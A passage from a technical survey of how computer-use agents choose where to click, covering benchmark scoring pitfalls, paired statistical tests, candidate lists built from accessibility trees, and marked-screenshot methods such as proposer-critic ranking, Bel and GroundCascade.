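Two papers can test the same model on the same benchmark and still measure different things, partly because image sizes differ. Zhao and colleagues first trained their model on images of at most 2000 × 2000 pixels but tested it on larger ones. Raising the training limit and shrinking large test images together added over 10 points on ScreenSpot-Pro. In a comparison by Tian and colleagues, one model had a limit of about a million pixels, while others received the screenshot at full size. A million-pixel limit shrinks a 3840 × 2160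 screenshot to about 35% of its original width, so a 16-pixel icon ends up less than 6 pixels wide.

A scoring program can also mistake pixels for thousandths, or the reverse, just as an executor can. Such errors may have reached published tables. Zhao and colleagues reproduce UI-Vision scores for Qwen3-VL-2B of 19.2% when the query describes the target's function and 0.0% when it names the target. The second task is normally no harder, so a mismatch in the prompt or the coordinate format is a more likely explanation than poor visual perception.

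Prompts can affect scores even without an outright failure. Phoulady and Ahmady Phoulady ran Qwen3.6-27B on UI-Vision with two interfaces for returning a click, and it scored 58.65% with one and 66.02% with the other. Serving conditions also differed, so the interface may not explain the whole gap. *PointerBench* uses one prompt for all the leading models it tests. This is fair in one sense, but it may favour models trained with a similar format.

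Scores also depend on which items are counted. On OSWorld-G, GroundCascade hit 451 of the 510 visible targets, or 88.4%. If it had run on all 564 items and never refused, the same clicks would have given it 80.0%. Papers don't always say which total they used. Tian and colleagues also report results on 510 targets, but with the original wording, and they describe all 510 as rectangular, whereas Phoulady and Ahmady Phoulady count 470 rectangles and 40 polygons. The number of items used from the ScreenSpot benchmarks varies too. *GUI-Libra* (2026) used 1,269 from ScreenSpot-v2 and 1,555 from ScreenSpot-Pro. Leaving out 26 ScreenSpot-Pro items could raise a score of 80% by up to 1.3 points if the model would have missed them all.

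The safest way to compare two systems is therefore for the same researchers to run both on the same items, using the settings each model's developers recommend.

### Sampling error and paired tests

A benchmark is a sample of the clicks an agent might need to make. If a model's true accuracy is *p* and the *n* items are independent, the standard error of its score is

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

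At 80% accuracy on the 1,581 items of ScreenSpot-Pro, the standard error is 1.0 percentage point, so a 95% interval extends about 2 points either way. At 76% on 510 OSWorld-G targets, the standard error is 1.9 points and the interval extends 3.7 points. At 72% on UI-Vision's 5,479 queries, the same calculation gives a standard error of 0.6 points. This is too low because the queries share only 1,156 distinct images, and queries about the same image tend to succeed or fail together.

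Comparing two models this way wastes information, because both answered the same items. Items that both hit or both missed don't help to decide which model is better. A paired test looks at the rest. If only model A hits *b* items and only model B hits *c*, their difference in accuracy is (*b* − *c*)/*n*, with a standard error of

$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

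On ScreenSpot-Pro, GroundCascade gained 61 correct answers and lost 19 compared with its strongest single model, which scored 82.67%, for a net improvement of 2.66 points. Treating the two scores as independent gives a standard error of 1.3 points and an interval from 0.1 to 5.2, which barely excludes zero. Pairing the results item by item reduces the standard error to 0.56 points and narrows the interval to 1.6 to 3.8. McNemar's test also uses this pairing. If each of the 80 items where the results differed were a coin toss, the probability of a split as uneven as 61 to 19 would be far less than one in a thousand.

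A paired test still can't separate two models with nearly the same accuracy. GTA1-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B differ by 0.31 points on ScreenSpot-v2, and Yuan and colleagues' paired interval for the difference runs from −1.26 to +1.81, which includes zero. The test result also applies only to the particular models tested. The same researchers trained a small model with two different reward rules and repeated the training with different random seeds. The first rule did significantly better on ScreenSpot-v2 with one seed (p = 0.03), and the second did significantly better with another (p = 0.02). Anyone who claims that a training method is better should therefore train several times and publish the result for each item so that others can run paired tests.

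### Extra scores for systems with a candidate list

Developers can't tell from a single accuracy figure whether to improve the list or the model that chooses from it. They also need coverage and selection accuracy, measured on the same items. Some benchmarks make it impossible to measure both. Li and colleagues note that VisualWebBench supplies the candidate targets, so a score in that format measures only selection.

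Tian and colleagues publish a similar breakdown for a system that crops a window around a first guess and has a second model click inside it. On ScreenSpot-Pro, with their larger model, a 1024-pixel window contained the target's centre 88.9% of the time, and the second model hit 82.4% of those targets. A 1536-pixel window contained the centre 92.2% of the time, but the second model hit only 80.6% of those targets. Overall accuracy rose only from 73.2% to 74.3%, because targets were harder to hit in the larger window, which offset much of the gain in coverage.

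Coverage for a list should depend on the click the executor would make. If the executor clicks an entry's centre, an entry that overlaps the target should count only if its centre is inside the target. Developers should also report the typical list length, since adding entries is an easy way to raise coverage.

The last result to publish is how the system behaves when no entry is correct. This requires two rates, how often it declines to click when it should and how often it declines when a correct entry is there. A system could get a perfect score on the first by always refusing, or on the second by never refusing. The 54 impossible items in OSWorld-G are too few for a precise estimate, since a refusal rate of 50% would have a standard error of 6.8 percentage points. Developers can make a much larger test by deleting the correct entry from the lists in ordinary items. They also have to delete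 any other entry with the same effect, such as a duplicate link, or a model that sensibly picks it will be scored as failing to refuse.

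## Lists built from page structure and screen text

A program that builds its candidate list from the DOM or the accessibility tree can look up where the buttons are, and most entries come with a label that a model can compare with the instruction. This is easiest on the web, because every page has a DOM. Ling and colleagues counted 175 interface agents built on Jev, of which 125 work on web pages and 50 on desktop or mobile software.

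### Jev Ultrafast

Jev Ultrafast is an open-source browser agent from the company Browser Use. Ling and colleagues traced its loop through the source code, so they describe how the agent works but not how often it succeeds.

Suppose the goal is to find a kettle in an online shop, and the page has a search box, a Search button and a sort menu. The program first makes a numbered list of the interactive controls. Each entry gives the control's label, its current value and the operations it supports, so the search box appears as an empty field that accepts text. The program then sends Jev this list, the goal, the recent actions and some context from the page.

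The request includes one question about the next operation, such as clicking, typing, selecting an option, scrolling, waiting or ending the task. It also includes a separate question about the target for each type of operation, such as which control to click or which field to type in. Jev answers all the questions together. If it chooses typing, the program uses its answer for typing (the search box) and discards the one for clicking (perhaps the Search button).

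Jev is asked the extra questions because it answers each question without seeing its other answers. If it were asked only one question about the target, it could choose "type" as the operation and the Search button as the target, just as the answers to separate row and column questions can point to an empty cell. Asking for a target under each possible operation prevents this mismatch without a second request.

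The program then checks that the answer is valid and acts on the element in the live page. Jev can't write the word "kettle", so a separate small language model produces the text from the goal and the page context. The agent can therefore choose the right field and still enter the wrong search text.

An agent that acts on page elements directly can use more than the screenshot shows. Browser Use's *speed matters* reports that the company's earlier DOM-based agent could read and use elements that weren't directly visible in screenshots. An automated judge that saw only screenshots missed those actions, so the company also gave it the state of the DOM. The risk is that an agent might activate a button behind a dialog that a person would have had to read first.

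### Reading the screen's text instead

If a program can't get a description of the controls, it can recognise the text on the screenshot and offer each piece as an option. The executor then clicks the centre of the piece the model chooses.

A list built from screen text contains less information than one built from page structure. Text recognition finds words and their positions, but it doesn't identify which words are buttons, whether a checkbox is ticked or which operations a control supports. The program therefore can't limit the choices to text fields when the next action is typing. An empty search box may be missing from the list because it contains no text. If the word "Email" is next to an empty field, the program can list the word, but clicking it may not put the cursor in the field.

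In the text editor from the earlier example, the document might contain the sentence "Save your work often". The list would then have two entries for "Save", and clicking one of them would only move the text cursor. If the toolbar had icons without words, no entry for "Save" would point to the button.

Accessibility descriptions can also include controls that aren't on the screen yet. Pressto, a keyboard tool for the Mac, lets people press a control by typing a few letters of its name. It isn't an AI agent, but it depends on the same descriptions. According to *Press any button on your Mac by name*, it lists every enabled menu item without opening the menus. A program that used the same descriptions could offer "File › Save" while the File menu was closed, whereas text recognition would find it only once the menu was open.

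Sometimes the screen image works better than the accessibility description. VOCR is an AI tool that interprets the screen image on a Mac. In the forum thread *New Computer Use Feature in VOCR v3.0.0-beta.4* (2026), a user reported using it to click something in Apple's Pages that a screen reader alone couldn't reach. This is one person's experience, but it fits the known gaps in accessibility descriptions. A program can use both the image and the description, as long as it merges entries for the same control.

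### ScopeAct and actions without a control

On Android, the accessibility tree takes the place of the DOM. *Jev-Mobile* (Zhang, 2026) pairs Jev with Qwen3.8-Max, a large model that reads images and text. The large model reads the screen, sets a short goal and supplies any text to be typed. Jev then chooses actions from the tree, one at a time, until it returns control by choosing "done" or "blocked". One decision by the large model can therefore cover several taps.

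Zhang tested the system on AndroidWorld, a benchmark with 116 task types that checks the phone's final state. Jev-Mobile completed 79% of the tasks. The large model completed 84% when it chose every action itself, and an agent with a separate visual grounding model completed 78%. A single run of 116 tasks has a standard error of nearly 4 percentage points, so these differences could be due to chance.

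The savings in time and money were clearer. In successful runs, Jev-Mobile took 133 seconds on average and cost $0.07 in model fees, compared with 197 seconds and $0.27 when the large model chose every action. Jev accounted for only 5 of the 133 seconds, so a faster model for choosing actions would have saved little more time.

Jev-Mobile had no way to tap something that was missing from the tree. A later version, *ScopeAct*, added a way to do this and replaced both models. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol plans, and GPT-6 Luna chooses from the list through OpenAI's Decisions interface. Unlike Jev, Luna also receives the screenshot. Because so much changed at once, comparing the two versions can't show how much the better list helped.

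ScopeAct still takes most of its candidates from visible, enabled controls, but Sol can add others. If a task requires a note called "Groceries", Sol can attach that text to the title field, and the program creates an option that enters the whole word at once. Sol can also supply up to three taps or three drags for each short goal, with positions as fractions of the screenshot's width and height. These become ordinary options in Luna's list.

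The researchers classified 14,823 operations from earlier agents' runs on AndroidWorld to find out how often agents need such actions. About 6% were taps on places without a control of their own, such as points on a map, or drags that went beyond ordinary scrolling. The share was 2.0% in successful runs and about 12% in failed ones. This may be because tasks that need these actions are harder, but an agent that is already failing may also tap in places that don't help.

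#### Results and ablations

The researchers ran each type of task three times with different details, for a total of 348 runs. With up to 100 actions and 30 minutes per task, ScopeAct succeeded in 96.3% of runs, and the best of ten other agents, Minitap, in 92.8%. The official limit is much tighter, with a median of 12 actions. ScopeAct completed 81.0% within it, against 79.3% for the next-best agent, M3A. (The figures for the longer limit come from a corrected checker that accepts some valid results the official one rejects. The corrections changed only 6 of ScopeAct's 348 results.)

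ScopeAct cost $0.10 and took 98 seconds per task under the longer limit. The six other agents that used Sol and succeeded in over 80% of runs cost $0.40 to $0.86 and took 175 to 464 seconds. But a list of candidates doesn't guarantee good results. V-Droid, which uses an 8-billion-parameter model to score candidate actions, completed only 52.0% of tasks.

The researchers then removed or replaced parts of ScopeAct. The table gives the percentage of successful runs.

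| Version of ScopeAct | Longer limit | Official limit |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 96.3 | 81.0 |
| Sol replaces Luna for choosing actions | 96.8 | 84.8 |
| No added coordinates | 93.4 | 74.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B replaces Luna | 89.9 | 57.8 |
| Sol chooses every action, without separate planning and review | 79.9 | 72.4 |
| No options for entering whole texts | 77.6 | 49.7 |
| No review at the end of the plan | 74.4 | 64.7 |
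| No help from Sol when Luna gets stuck | 60.3 | 58.0 |
| Simple list of all visible tree nodes | 58.0 | 46.6 |
| Luna works without Sol | 16.7 | 16.7 |

How the program built the list mattered far more than replacing Luna with a stronger model. The simple list gave every visible node a tap, a long press and four swipes, whether or not the node supported them. It listed these in tree order and stopped at 253 entries. It also had no text options or added coordinates, so several problems contributed to the drop to 58.0%. The lack of text options alone raised the number of actions per task from 14.3 to 34.7, because the agent had to tap out words on the on-screen keyboard.

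Coordinates improved the average by only 2.9 points, but some tasks depended on them. The five task types that involve drawing or maps account for 15 runs. In 10 of those runs, the agent succeeded with coordinates and failed without them.

Replacing Luna with Sol raised success by half a point under the longer limit but made the choices 22 times as expensive. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B did worse, especially under the official limit. One reason may be that it rarely chose to return control to the planner, averaging 0.02 times per task compared with Luna's 0.85.

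Even Sol completed only 79.9% of tasks when it chose from the same kind of list without the separate planning, rescue and review steps. ScopeAct's high score therefore depended on those steps as well as on a well-built list.

### GUI-JEPA and one score per candidate

A system can also score a list without a text-generating model. *GUI-JEPA* (Wang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) describes one built around a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). In a JEPA, an image model learns to predict its own internal representation of hidden parts of an image instead of their pixels.

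The program lists up to 80 visible controls from the accessibility tree as candidates, along with eight general actions such as scrolling and going back. The image model processes the screenshot once. A second network then combines the result with each candidate's action type, position and image region to represent that candidate separately. The system scores each representation against the instruction and, for controls, adds a score for how well the label matches it. It chooses the candidate with the highest total.

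For typed text, another small model ranks phrases in the instruction and copies the best one. The system doesn't have to generate text, but it can't enter anything that isn't in the instruction.

The researchers tested GUI-JEPA on AndroidControl, a collection of recorded phone tasks. AndroidWorld runs each task, but AndroidControl only compares each predicted action with the one a person took. Averaged over three training runs, GUI-JEPA matched the recorded action in 77.6% of test steps when given an instruction for that step, and in 52.9% when given only the overall goal. The second score probably understates how often its actions were useful, because the scoring counts equivalent routes as wrong, such as clicking an app's icon when the recording opened the app directly.

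On the test tasks that most resembled its training data, GUI-JEPA scored 83.1% with step instructions and 60.1% with the goal alone. A 7-billion-parameter model that the researchers fine-tuned and gave the same information scored 91.0% and 70.9%. GUI-JEPA was faster, taking a median of 52 to 74 milliseconds per step, compared with 207 for the 7-billion-parameter model. These times exclude capturing the screenshot and reading the tree, which both systems have to do.

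#### How often the recorded action was in the list

Wang and colleagues also found that 4,961 of the 5,083 recorded clicks and long presses in the full test (97.6%) fell inside at least one candidate. The average list had about 22 controls, and the limit of 80 affected only 22 of the 8,444 steps.

Missing candidates caused few of the errors. The 122 uncovered actions make up 1.4% of all steps, while the system got 22.4% of steps wrong with step instructions and 47.1% with the goal alone. For this system, choosing better from the list would help much more than making the list longer.

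The 97.6% figure is somewhat inflated because the test assigns each recorded click to the smallest candidate that contains it. If the tree has one large clickable element for a whole map, any tap on the map counts as covered, and choosing that element counts as correct. But an executor that clicked the element's centre would usually hit the wrong place.

### Why candidates are missing or misleading

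A target can be in the list and still be hard to choose. Pressto leaves out buttons with no title or description, because the user would have nothing to type to select them. Jev-Mobile would keep such a button and label it with the first of these it finds: visible text, a description, a hint, an internal resource name or the type of control. A dustbin icon could therefore be listed as "ImageButton 17", and Jev could not tell from that label that the button deletes something.

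GUI-JEPA depends heavily on labels. Wang and colleagues measured how often it picked the correct target on steps that had step instructions and where it had correctly decided to click. When they switched off the part that compares labels with the instruction, that share fell from 89.8% to 30.9%. They didn't retrain the system without labels, and it receives the screenshot at only 224 × 224 pixels, so a model with better vision might manage without labels. But the result suggests that giving a model a screenshot doesn't make labels unnecessary.

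#### Applications that draw their own interface

An application that draws its controls as a picture, like the toolbar in the earlier example, may leave them out of the tree. Pressto gives games, canvas-drawn apps and some cross-platform toolkits as examples of software that exposes little or nothing to macOS.

Pressto falls back on a keyboard-controlled grid in these applications. An agent can do the same, or use text recognition for words and free coordinates for everything else. Maps and drawing canvases need free coordinates even when the application has excellent accessibility support, because a person may want to click any point inside a single element.

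#### Trees that arrive late or change too soon

An accessibility tree can be incomplete just because the program reads it too early. Firefox and Chromium-based applications build the tree only when an assistive tool requests it. When Pressto first opens over such an application, the window's controls may appear about a second after the menu items. Jev can answer in less than a tenth of a second, so an agent could make several decisions from a nearly empty list before the controls appear. Waiting until the tree stops changing would prevent some of these errors but slow the agent down.

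The tree can also go out of date before the click, for example if a dialog opens. Jev-Mobile therefore checks the chosen candidate against a fresh reading of the screen before it acts. If the phone's response is unclear after an action that would be harmful to repeat, such as sending a message, the system inspects the screen again instead of retrying.

#### Several controls with the same name

An inbox may have a "Delete" button next to each of twenty messages. If the list contains only names, the model can't tell which button belongs to the message the user mentioned. Numbering the entries lets the executor identify the button the model chose, but doesn't help the model choose between identical descriptions. The program that builds the list has to add nearby text, such as the sender or subject, as ScopeAct does.

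*HobbyLM* (Ganesan, Hariharan and Prabhurajhan, 2026) describes a small Windows agent that also has this problem in its output. The agent names a target by its text and control type, such as a button called "Delete", without coordinates. In the inbox example, even a model that had identified the right message to delete would return a name that fits all twenty buttons.

Distinct names don't always prevent confusion. According to the instructions for ScopeAct's planner, Luna loses its place in a sequence of similar keys, such as the digits on a keypad, so the planner must give each key its own short goal.

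#### Lists that don't fit in the model

HobbyLM's agent has 500 million parameters and reads the Windows accessibility tree as text, with one line per element. Its context, the amount of text it can process at once, is 2,048 tokens. For a tree of 100 elements, that is about 20 tokens per element, before counting the user's instruction. Of the 100-element trees, 58% were too long, so Ganesan and colleagues kept at most 45 elements, with interactive controls first.

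This rule is sensible because a paragraph of text is less likely than a button to be the target. But in a window with 80 buttons, it would drop at least 35 of them from the list. The agent returned exactly the right action in 78.4% of held-out examples based on real Windows applications. The researchers had rejected generated actions whose target wasn't in the tree, so this score is better evidence of how well the agent chooses from the shortened list than of how often the list contains what a user needs.

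Other ways of shortening a list have different weaknesses. GUI-JEPA keeps the 80 smallest controls, which protects individual buttons but can remove a large scrolling area. The simple list in ScopeAct's ablation kept nodes in tree order, so it could drop a button near the end even if the instruction named that button. A program could instead rank the controls by how well they match the instruction before cutting the list, but it would then lose correct targets with poor labels.

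### Images and boxes in Jev 1.14

Images can avoid some of these problems. TypeSafe AI introduced image input and Box, the answer type that returns a rectangle, in *Jev*, its announcement of version 1.14. Developers can put an image in the state, the instructions or the description of an option. A program could therefore offer a small picture of an unlabelled icon as one of the choices instead of describing it in words.

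Box doesn't need a candidate list, because the executor can click the centre of the rectangle. The agent can therefore click a button that an application has drawn on a canvas and left out of its accessibility tree. But the developer gives up the protection of a list in which every entry corresponds to a real control. The rectangle may surround a look-alike or an empty part of the screen and, like a bare pair of coordinates, it gives the model no way to report that the target isn't there.

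TypeSafe AI released the new features as experiments under the label "danger zone" and warned that their performance is still too uneven to vouch for in production. It said that all models, including Jev, do worse with images than with text alone, and advised developers to break questions into the simplest possible parts. The same release let developers turn on a longer context, which would make room for longer lists, but the company strongly recommends keeping the context short because Jev becomes less reliable as the context grows.

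## Labels and candidate points drawn on the screenshot

A text list gives the model each control's name, but usually not its appearance. A program can instead draw the candidates on the screenshot. The model then chooses the number next to a button, or judges whether a dot showing where the click would land is in the right place. Early systems did this because models couldn't write accurate coordinates. In newer systems, the model writes the coordinates itself, and the marks help check them.

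### Numbers on every element

Yang, Zhang and colleagues introduced Set-of-Mark prompting in 2023 for GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that could describe images well but was poor at giving positions. A segmentation program divides the image into regions and draws a number on each. The model answers with a number, and the program looks up the matching region. For screenshots, the regions can also come from an icon detector or the accessibility tree.

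The result depends on how the program divides the screen. If it treats the four buttons in the toolbar example as one region, Save has no number of its own. The centre of that region is in the gap between Open and Save, so a click there does nothing.

In a 2024 comparison, the web agent SeeAct had GPT-4V describe its next action and then identify the element to act on. The comparison covered three ways of identifying it: stating the element's type and text for a program to look up, choosing from a written list, and choosing a label drawn on the screenshot. The written list worked best. With drawn labels, GPT-4V often described the right element but gave the label of a neighbouring one.

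The first tests on OSWorld compared plain screenshots, screenshots with the accessibility tree as text, and screenshots marked with boxes. GPT-4V did much better with the marked screenshots than with the plain ones, but no better than with the tree as text. GPT-4o gained nothing from the marks. The boxes came from the accessibility tree, so GPT-4V's improvement may have come partly from the information about which parts of the screen were controls.

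For models that can't write usable coordinates, some developers draw a labelled grid over the screenshot instead. The model outputs a cell label such as "C7", and the executor clicks the centre of that cell. This needs no detector, but if the grid is coarse, a small target may not contain the centre of any cell. The lines and labels also hide part of the screen.

Models trained to write coordinates removed much of the need for drawn labels and candidate points. *Measure Twice, Click Once* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4o, writing coordinates directly, hit 20.1% of targets on ScreenSpot-v2 and 0.8% on ScreenSpot-Pro. Qwen3-VL-4B, a much later model with only 4 billion parameters, hit 88.7% and 46.4%. A model like Qwen3-VL-4B can supply its own candidate points.

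### Five proposals and a critic

Wang and colleagues use one model as both proposer and critic. The proposer receives the screenshot and writes five different points, which a program draws on the screenshot with identifiers from 0 to 4. The critic receives the clean and marked screenshots and ranks the points, and the click goes to the top-ranked point.

In one example from Blender, a 3D graphics program, the instruction is to enter Sculpt mode and use the Inflate brush. The proposer puts points on the mode tab, the brush icon, another tab and two places in the drawing area. The critic ranks the brush icon first.

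Averaging predictions that fall on different icons can put the click in the empty space between them. The critic did better than four such ways of combining eight separate predictions, but an untrained critic is unreliable. The researchers found that existing models could reject random points but struggled with the proposer's mistakes, which tend to land on plausible controls.

They therefore train both roles together with reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earn a higher reward more likely. Each proposed point *p* gets a score for its distance from the target's centre *c*:

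$$s=\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert p-c\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here σ is half the target's width, or 16 pixels for the Save button. A point at the centre scores 1, one 16 pixels away scores 0.61, and one at the centre of the Print button scores 0.08.

The proposer's accuracy reward gives more weight to its better points. If one point is perfect and the other four are far away, the weighted score is 0.40, compared with 0.20 for a simple average. The proposer also gets separate rewards for placing points inside the target and for spreading them out. The critic gets the score of its top choice, plus a reward for ranking the whole list well.

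The rewards for spread and for ranking start small. The proposer's reward for spread grows as the critic gets better at ranking, because scattered points are of little use if the critic can't rank them. The critic's reward for ranking grows as the proposer becomes more accurate.

The table gives results for Qwen3-VL-4B in percent. For coverage, at least one of the five points had to hit the target.

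| Benchmark | One direct click, untrained | Coverage, untrained | Critic's choice, untrained | Coverage, trained | Critic's choice, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenSpot-v2 | 88.7 | 91.3 | 79.3 | 93.1 | 92.6 |
| ScreenSpot-Pro | 46.4 | 41.2 | 29.3 | 59.8 | 56.4 |
| OSWorld-G | 55.3 | 51.1 | 32.8 | 63.2 | 59.4 |
| UI-Vision, queries that name the target | 27.2 | 25.8 | 16.4 | 36.8 | 30.5 |

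Without training, the method made the model much worse. On three of the four benchmarks, five proposed points were less likely to include a hit than one direct click, probably because the model is prompted to spread them out. The critic then failed to select many of the hits that remained. On ScreenSpot-Pro, training raised coverage from 41.2% to 59.8% and selection accuracy from 71% to 94%. Most of the remaining errors therefore occurred because no proposed point hit the target.

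The trained system should be compared with a single direct click, which it beats by 10.0 points on ScreenSpot-Pro and about 3 to 4 on the others. Even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the marks, because the researchers didn't give a single-click model the same reinforcement learning. Their larger version, built on Qwen3-VL-8B, gained 8.6 points on ScreenSpot-Pro but only 0.1 on ScreenSpot-v2, and lost 1.7 on MMBench-GUI.

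Simpler rewards got most of the way. When the researchers trained the same two roles with accuracy rewards alone, the critic's choice was right 53.4% of the time on ScreenSpot-Pro, 3.0 points below the full method. They also removed parts of the full method one at a time:

| Version | Coverage | Critic's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 70.0 | 67.3 |
| Fixed reward weights | 62.6 | 57.5 |
| No reward for spreading points | 66.7 | 63.2 |
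| No reward for ranking the list | 69.3 | 64.9 |

Using fixed weights hurt performance more than removing either extra reward. Removing the reward for spread mainly reduced coverage, while removing the reward for ranking mainly hurt selection.

### Scoring each action alone

When five points on one image are ranked only against each other, one ranks first even if all are wrong. *Bel* avoids this because Jev scores each action on a separate copy of the screenshot, marked with that action.

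The agent's own model proposes its preferred action, then eight random alternatives. The program merges clicks that fall in the same cell of a 100 × 100 grid, which leaves an average of 4.7 distinct actions. Jev also receives the instruction and the history. Typing, scrolling and stopping have no mark on the screenshot but get the same kind of score, so the program can compare them with clicks.

The program keeps the preferred action unless that action scores below a threshold and another action scores higher by at least a set margin. For GUI-R1-3B, a small model trained to operate interfaces, the threshold is 0.8 and the margin is zero. If the preferred click on Open scores 0.35 and an alternative click on Save scores 0.90, the agent clicks Save. If the preferred click scores 0.85, the agent keeps it regardless of the other scores.

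Bel can abstain only from overriding the agent's preferred action. If that action scores 0.10 and the best alternative scores 0.15, Bel executes the alternative, even though both scores are low.

Bel raised GUI-R1-3B's average success on six sets of recorded steps from 60.7% to 65.4%. A majority vote over the same nine answers reached 61.5%, and Qwen3-VL-8B, judging the same marked screenshots, reached 62.8%. The scoring allows large position errors, because a click counts as correct if its distance from the recorded point is within 14% of the screen size. On the 1512-pixel-wide screen in the toolbar example, that is 212 pixels, so a click on any of the four buttons would count as correct.

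Accuracy also rose on stricter tests. On ScreenSpot-Pro, where the click must be inside the target's box, it rose from 28.5% to 33.7%. On Multimodal-Mind2Web, a set of recorded web tasks, a step is correct only if the element, operation and any typed value are all right. GUI-R1-3B's preferred action was correct in 38.0% of steps, Bel's choice in 50.8%, and at least one candidate in 63.2%. When at least one candidate was correct, Bel chose correctly about 80% of the time, compared with 60% for always keeping the preferred action.

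Jev had fewer errors to correct when the model was stronger. With Qwen3-VL-235B, Bel raised average step success from 67.8% to 73.0%, but choosing the click where most of the nine answers overlapped reached 72.7% without Jev. The largest gain, 12.1 points, was for the general-purpose Qwen2.5-VL-3B, and some of it came from replacing answers that the program couldn't parse.

Jev recovered significantly less of the gain when it got the screenshot with the click's coordinates as text than when the point was drawn on the screenshot. Most of the repairs, though, corrected a wrong element or type of action rather than a click that narrowly missed. On one set of long phone tasks, the most common mistake was stopping too early.

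Bel also raised task success on live phone tasks and simple web tasks with both models tested. On AndroidWorld, it beat majority voting by 6.6 to 13.5 points with Qwen2.5-VL-7B and by 2.9 to 11.5 points with Qwen3-VL-8B (95% intervals). These runs used thresholds chosen for GUI-R1-3B, so the method doesn't seem to need careful tuning for each model.

### Asking a second model when two views disagree

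GroundCascade also compares several points, but it relies on how far apart they are, without drawing anything on the screenshot or using a critic.

A first model predicts a click on the full screenshot, then a second click on a crop around that point, half as wide and half as high as the screen. If the two points differ by no more than 1% of the screen's width and height, the program accepts the one from the crop. On a 1920 × 1080 screen, that allows a difference of about 19 pixels horizontally and 11 vertically.

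Otherwise a second model makes the same two predictions, and the program prefers the model whose own two points are closer together:

1. If the models' cropped predictions are within 4% of each other, the program takes the preferred model's cropped prediction.
2. If not, but their full-screen predictions are within 0.5%, it takes the preferred model's full-screen prediction. This can rescue a correct click that was lost when the crop cut off useful context.
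3. If neither pair agrees, a final call gets a crop containing all the points, without marks or coordinates, and predicts afresh. A shorter version of the system skips this call and takes the preferred model's cropped prediction.

On ScreenSpot-Pro, the first test sent 390 of the 1,581 items to the second model. The first model's cropped prediction was wrong on 40.3% of those items, compared with 9.8% of the rest, so disagreement was a useful sign of error.

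Phoulady and Ahmady Phoulady also checked whether the extra calls would have helped just as much on randomly chosen items. With the shorter version, the gains over the stronger model's own two predictions were:

| Benchmark | Gain when disagreement chooses the items | Average gain when chance chooses them |
|---|---|---|
| ScreenSpot-Pro | 1.52 points | 0.28 points |
| OSWorld-G, refined wording | 1.96 points | 0.22 points |
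| UI-Vision | 2.56 points | 0.69 points |

The second model was weaker than the first on all three benchmarks, so it helped by making different mistakes. The final call was less dependable, adding 18 correct answers on ScreenSpot-Pro but losing five on UI-Vision.

Checking whether two predictions agree doesn't catch an error when the model makes the same mistake twice. Of the full system's 232 errors on ScreenSpot-Pro, 117 passed this first test, and in 113 of those both predictions were wrong. In 48 of the 232 errors, the system had produced a correct point but didn't return it. A perfect critic choosing among the candidate points could therefore have raised accuracy by at most 3.0 percentage points.

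### Correcting a click after seeing where it lands

In another approach, the model picks a point without a list of candidates, a program draws that point on the screenshot, and the model can then move it.

In *See, Point, Refine*, Mittal, Mittal and colleagues (2026) tested a program that lets a model correct its misses. After a miss, the program draws a red cross where the model pointed, gives it the old coordinates and asks again. Each attempt starts from a clean screenshot, so old crosses don't accumulate. The test used 257 cursor positions in the code editor VS Code. Of these, 171 were between particular characters, where an error of a few pixels can put new text in the wrong place.

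The researchers report that feedback generally helped, most of all with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, but their test gave the models information that a working agent wouldn't have. The program checked each click against the answer key, told the model when it had missed, and stopped once it hit the target. With that help, a model that hits the target half the time would succeed within three independent attempts 87.5% of the time, even if it ignored the cross. A fairer control would allow the same number of attempts without the cross.

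A working agent has to decide when to stop. *Learning GUI Grounding with Spatial Reasoning from Visual Feedback* (2025) trains a model to move a drawn cursor until the model judges that the cursor is on the target or runs out of moves. In a comparison by Wang and colleagues, this model scored 56.5% on ScreenSpot-Pro, close to the score of their own 4-billion-parameter system. *LookAgain* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) adds an enlarged patch around the marked point so the model can inspect what it is about to click. It first trains the model on examples of correcting the point, then rewards only the correctness of the final answer. *Chain-of-Ground* (2025) uses no training and passes the marked prediction through two more rounds.

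This method is weak because the model checks its own work. If it mistook Print for Save the first time, a cross on Print may look correct to it. Wang and colleagues make this objection to self-correction, but it also applies to their own critic, since the same model plays both roles.

#### Waiting for a sign of trouble

*Visual Test-time Scaling for GUI Agent Grounding* (Luo, Logeswaran and colleagues, 2025) describes RegionFocus, a method that corrects a click only when something seems wrong. On a live page, one sign is a click with no visible effect. On a static screenshot, the model judges its own prediction. The model then picks a point to focus on, examines one or more crops around it and proposes an action for each. The program draws the proposed clicks as pink stars on the full screenshot, and the model chooses one.

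If a retry also fails, RegionFocus leaves a numbered star at the failed spot until an action works. An earlier version listed these spots as text coordinates, but the model kept returning to them. On ScreenSpot-Pro, RegionFocus raised Qwen2.5-VL-72B's accuracy from 47.8% to 61.6%. That gain includes the benefit of enlarging small targets, so it is weak evidence for the effect of the stars alone.

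Checking for a visible effect after each click catches clicks on empty space, but not clicks that activate the wrong button. If the agent clicks Open instead of Save, a dialog appears, so the check passes. If the agent clicks Delete by mistake, the check also comes too late to prevent the deletion.

### How many model calls each method needs

| Method | Model calls for one click decision |
|---|---|
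| Set-of-Mark | 1, plus a segmentation program or detector |
| Five proposals and a critic | 2, each with written reasoning |
| Bel | 9 answers from the agent's model and, on average, 4.7 calls to Jev |
| GroundCascade, full version | 2.42 to 2.73 on average |
| See, Point, Refine | 1 per attempt |
| RegionFocus | 1, plus any check; several more after a warning |

Scoring the candidates for 1,000 steps cost $0.83 with Jev, $3.79 with Qwen3-VL-235B and $34.93 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Bel's figure leaves out the nine answers from the agent's own model, which could easily cost more than the scoring.

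GroundCascade enlarges each crop to the size of the full screenshot, so zooming in doesn't reduce the compute per call. Changing the order of the models has more effect. Putting an 8-billion-parameter model first on ScreenSpot-Pro cut calls to the 32-billion-parameter model from 2.06 to 0.54 per item. Accuracy fell from 85.33% to 83.93%, which may be acceptable for an agent that makes many easy clicks.

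### When a mark hides or confuses the target

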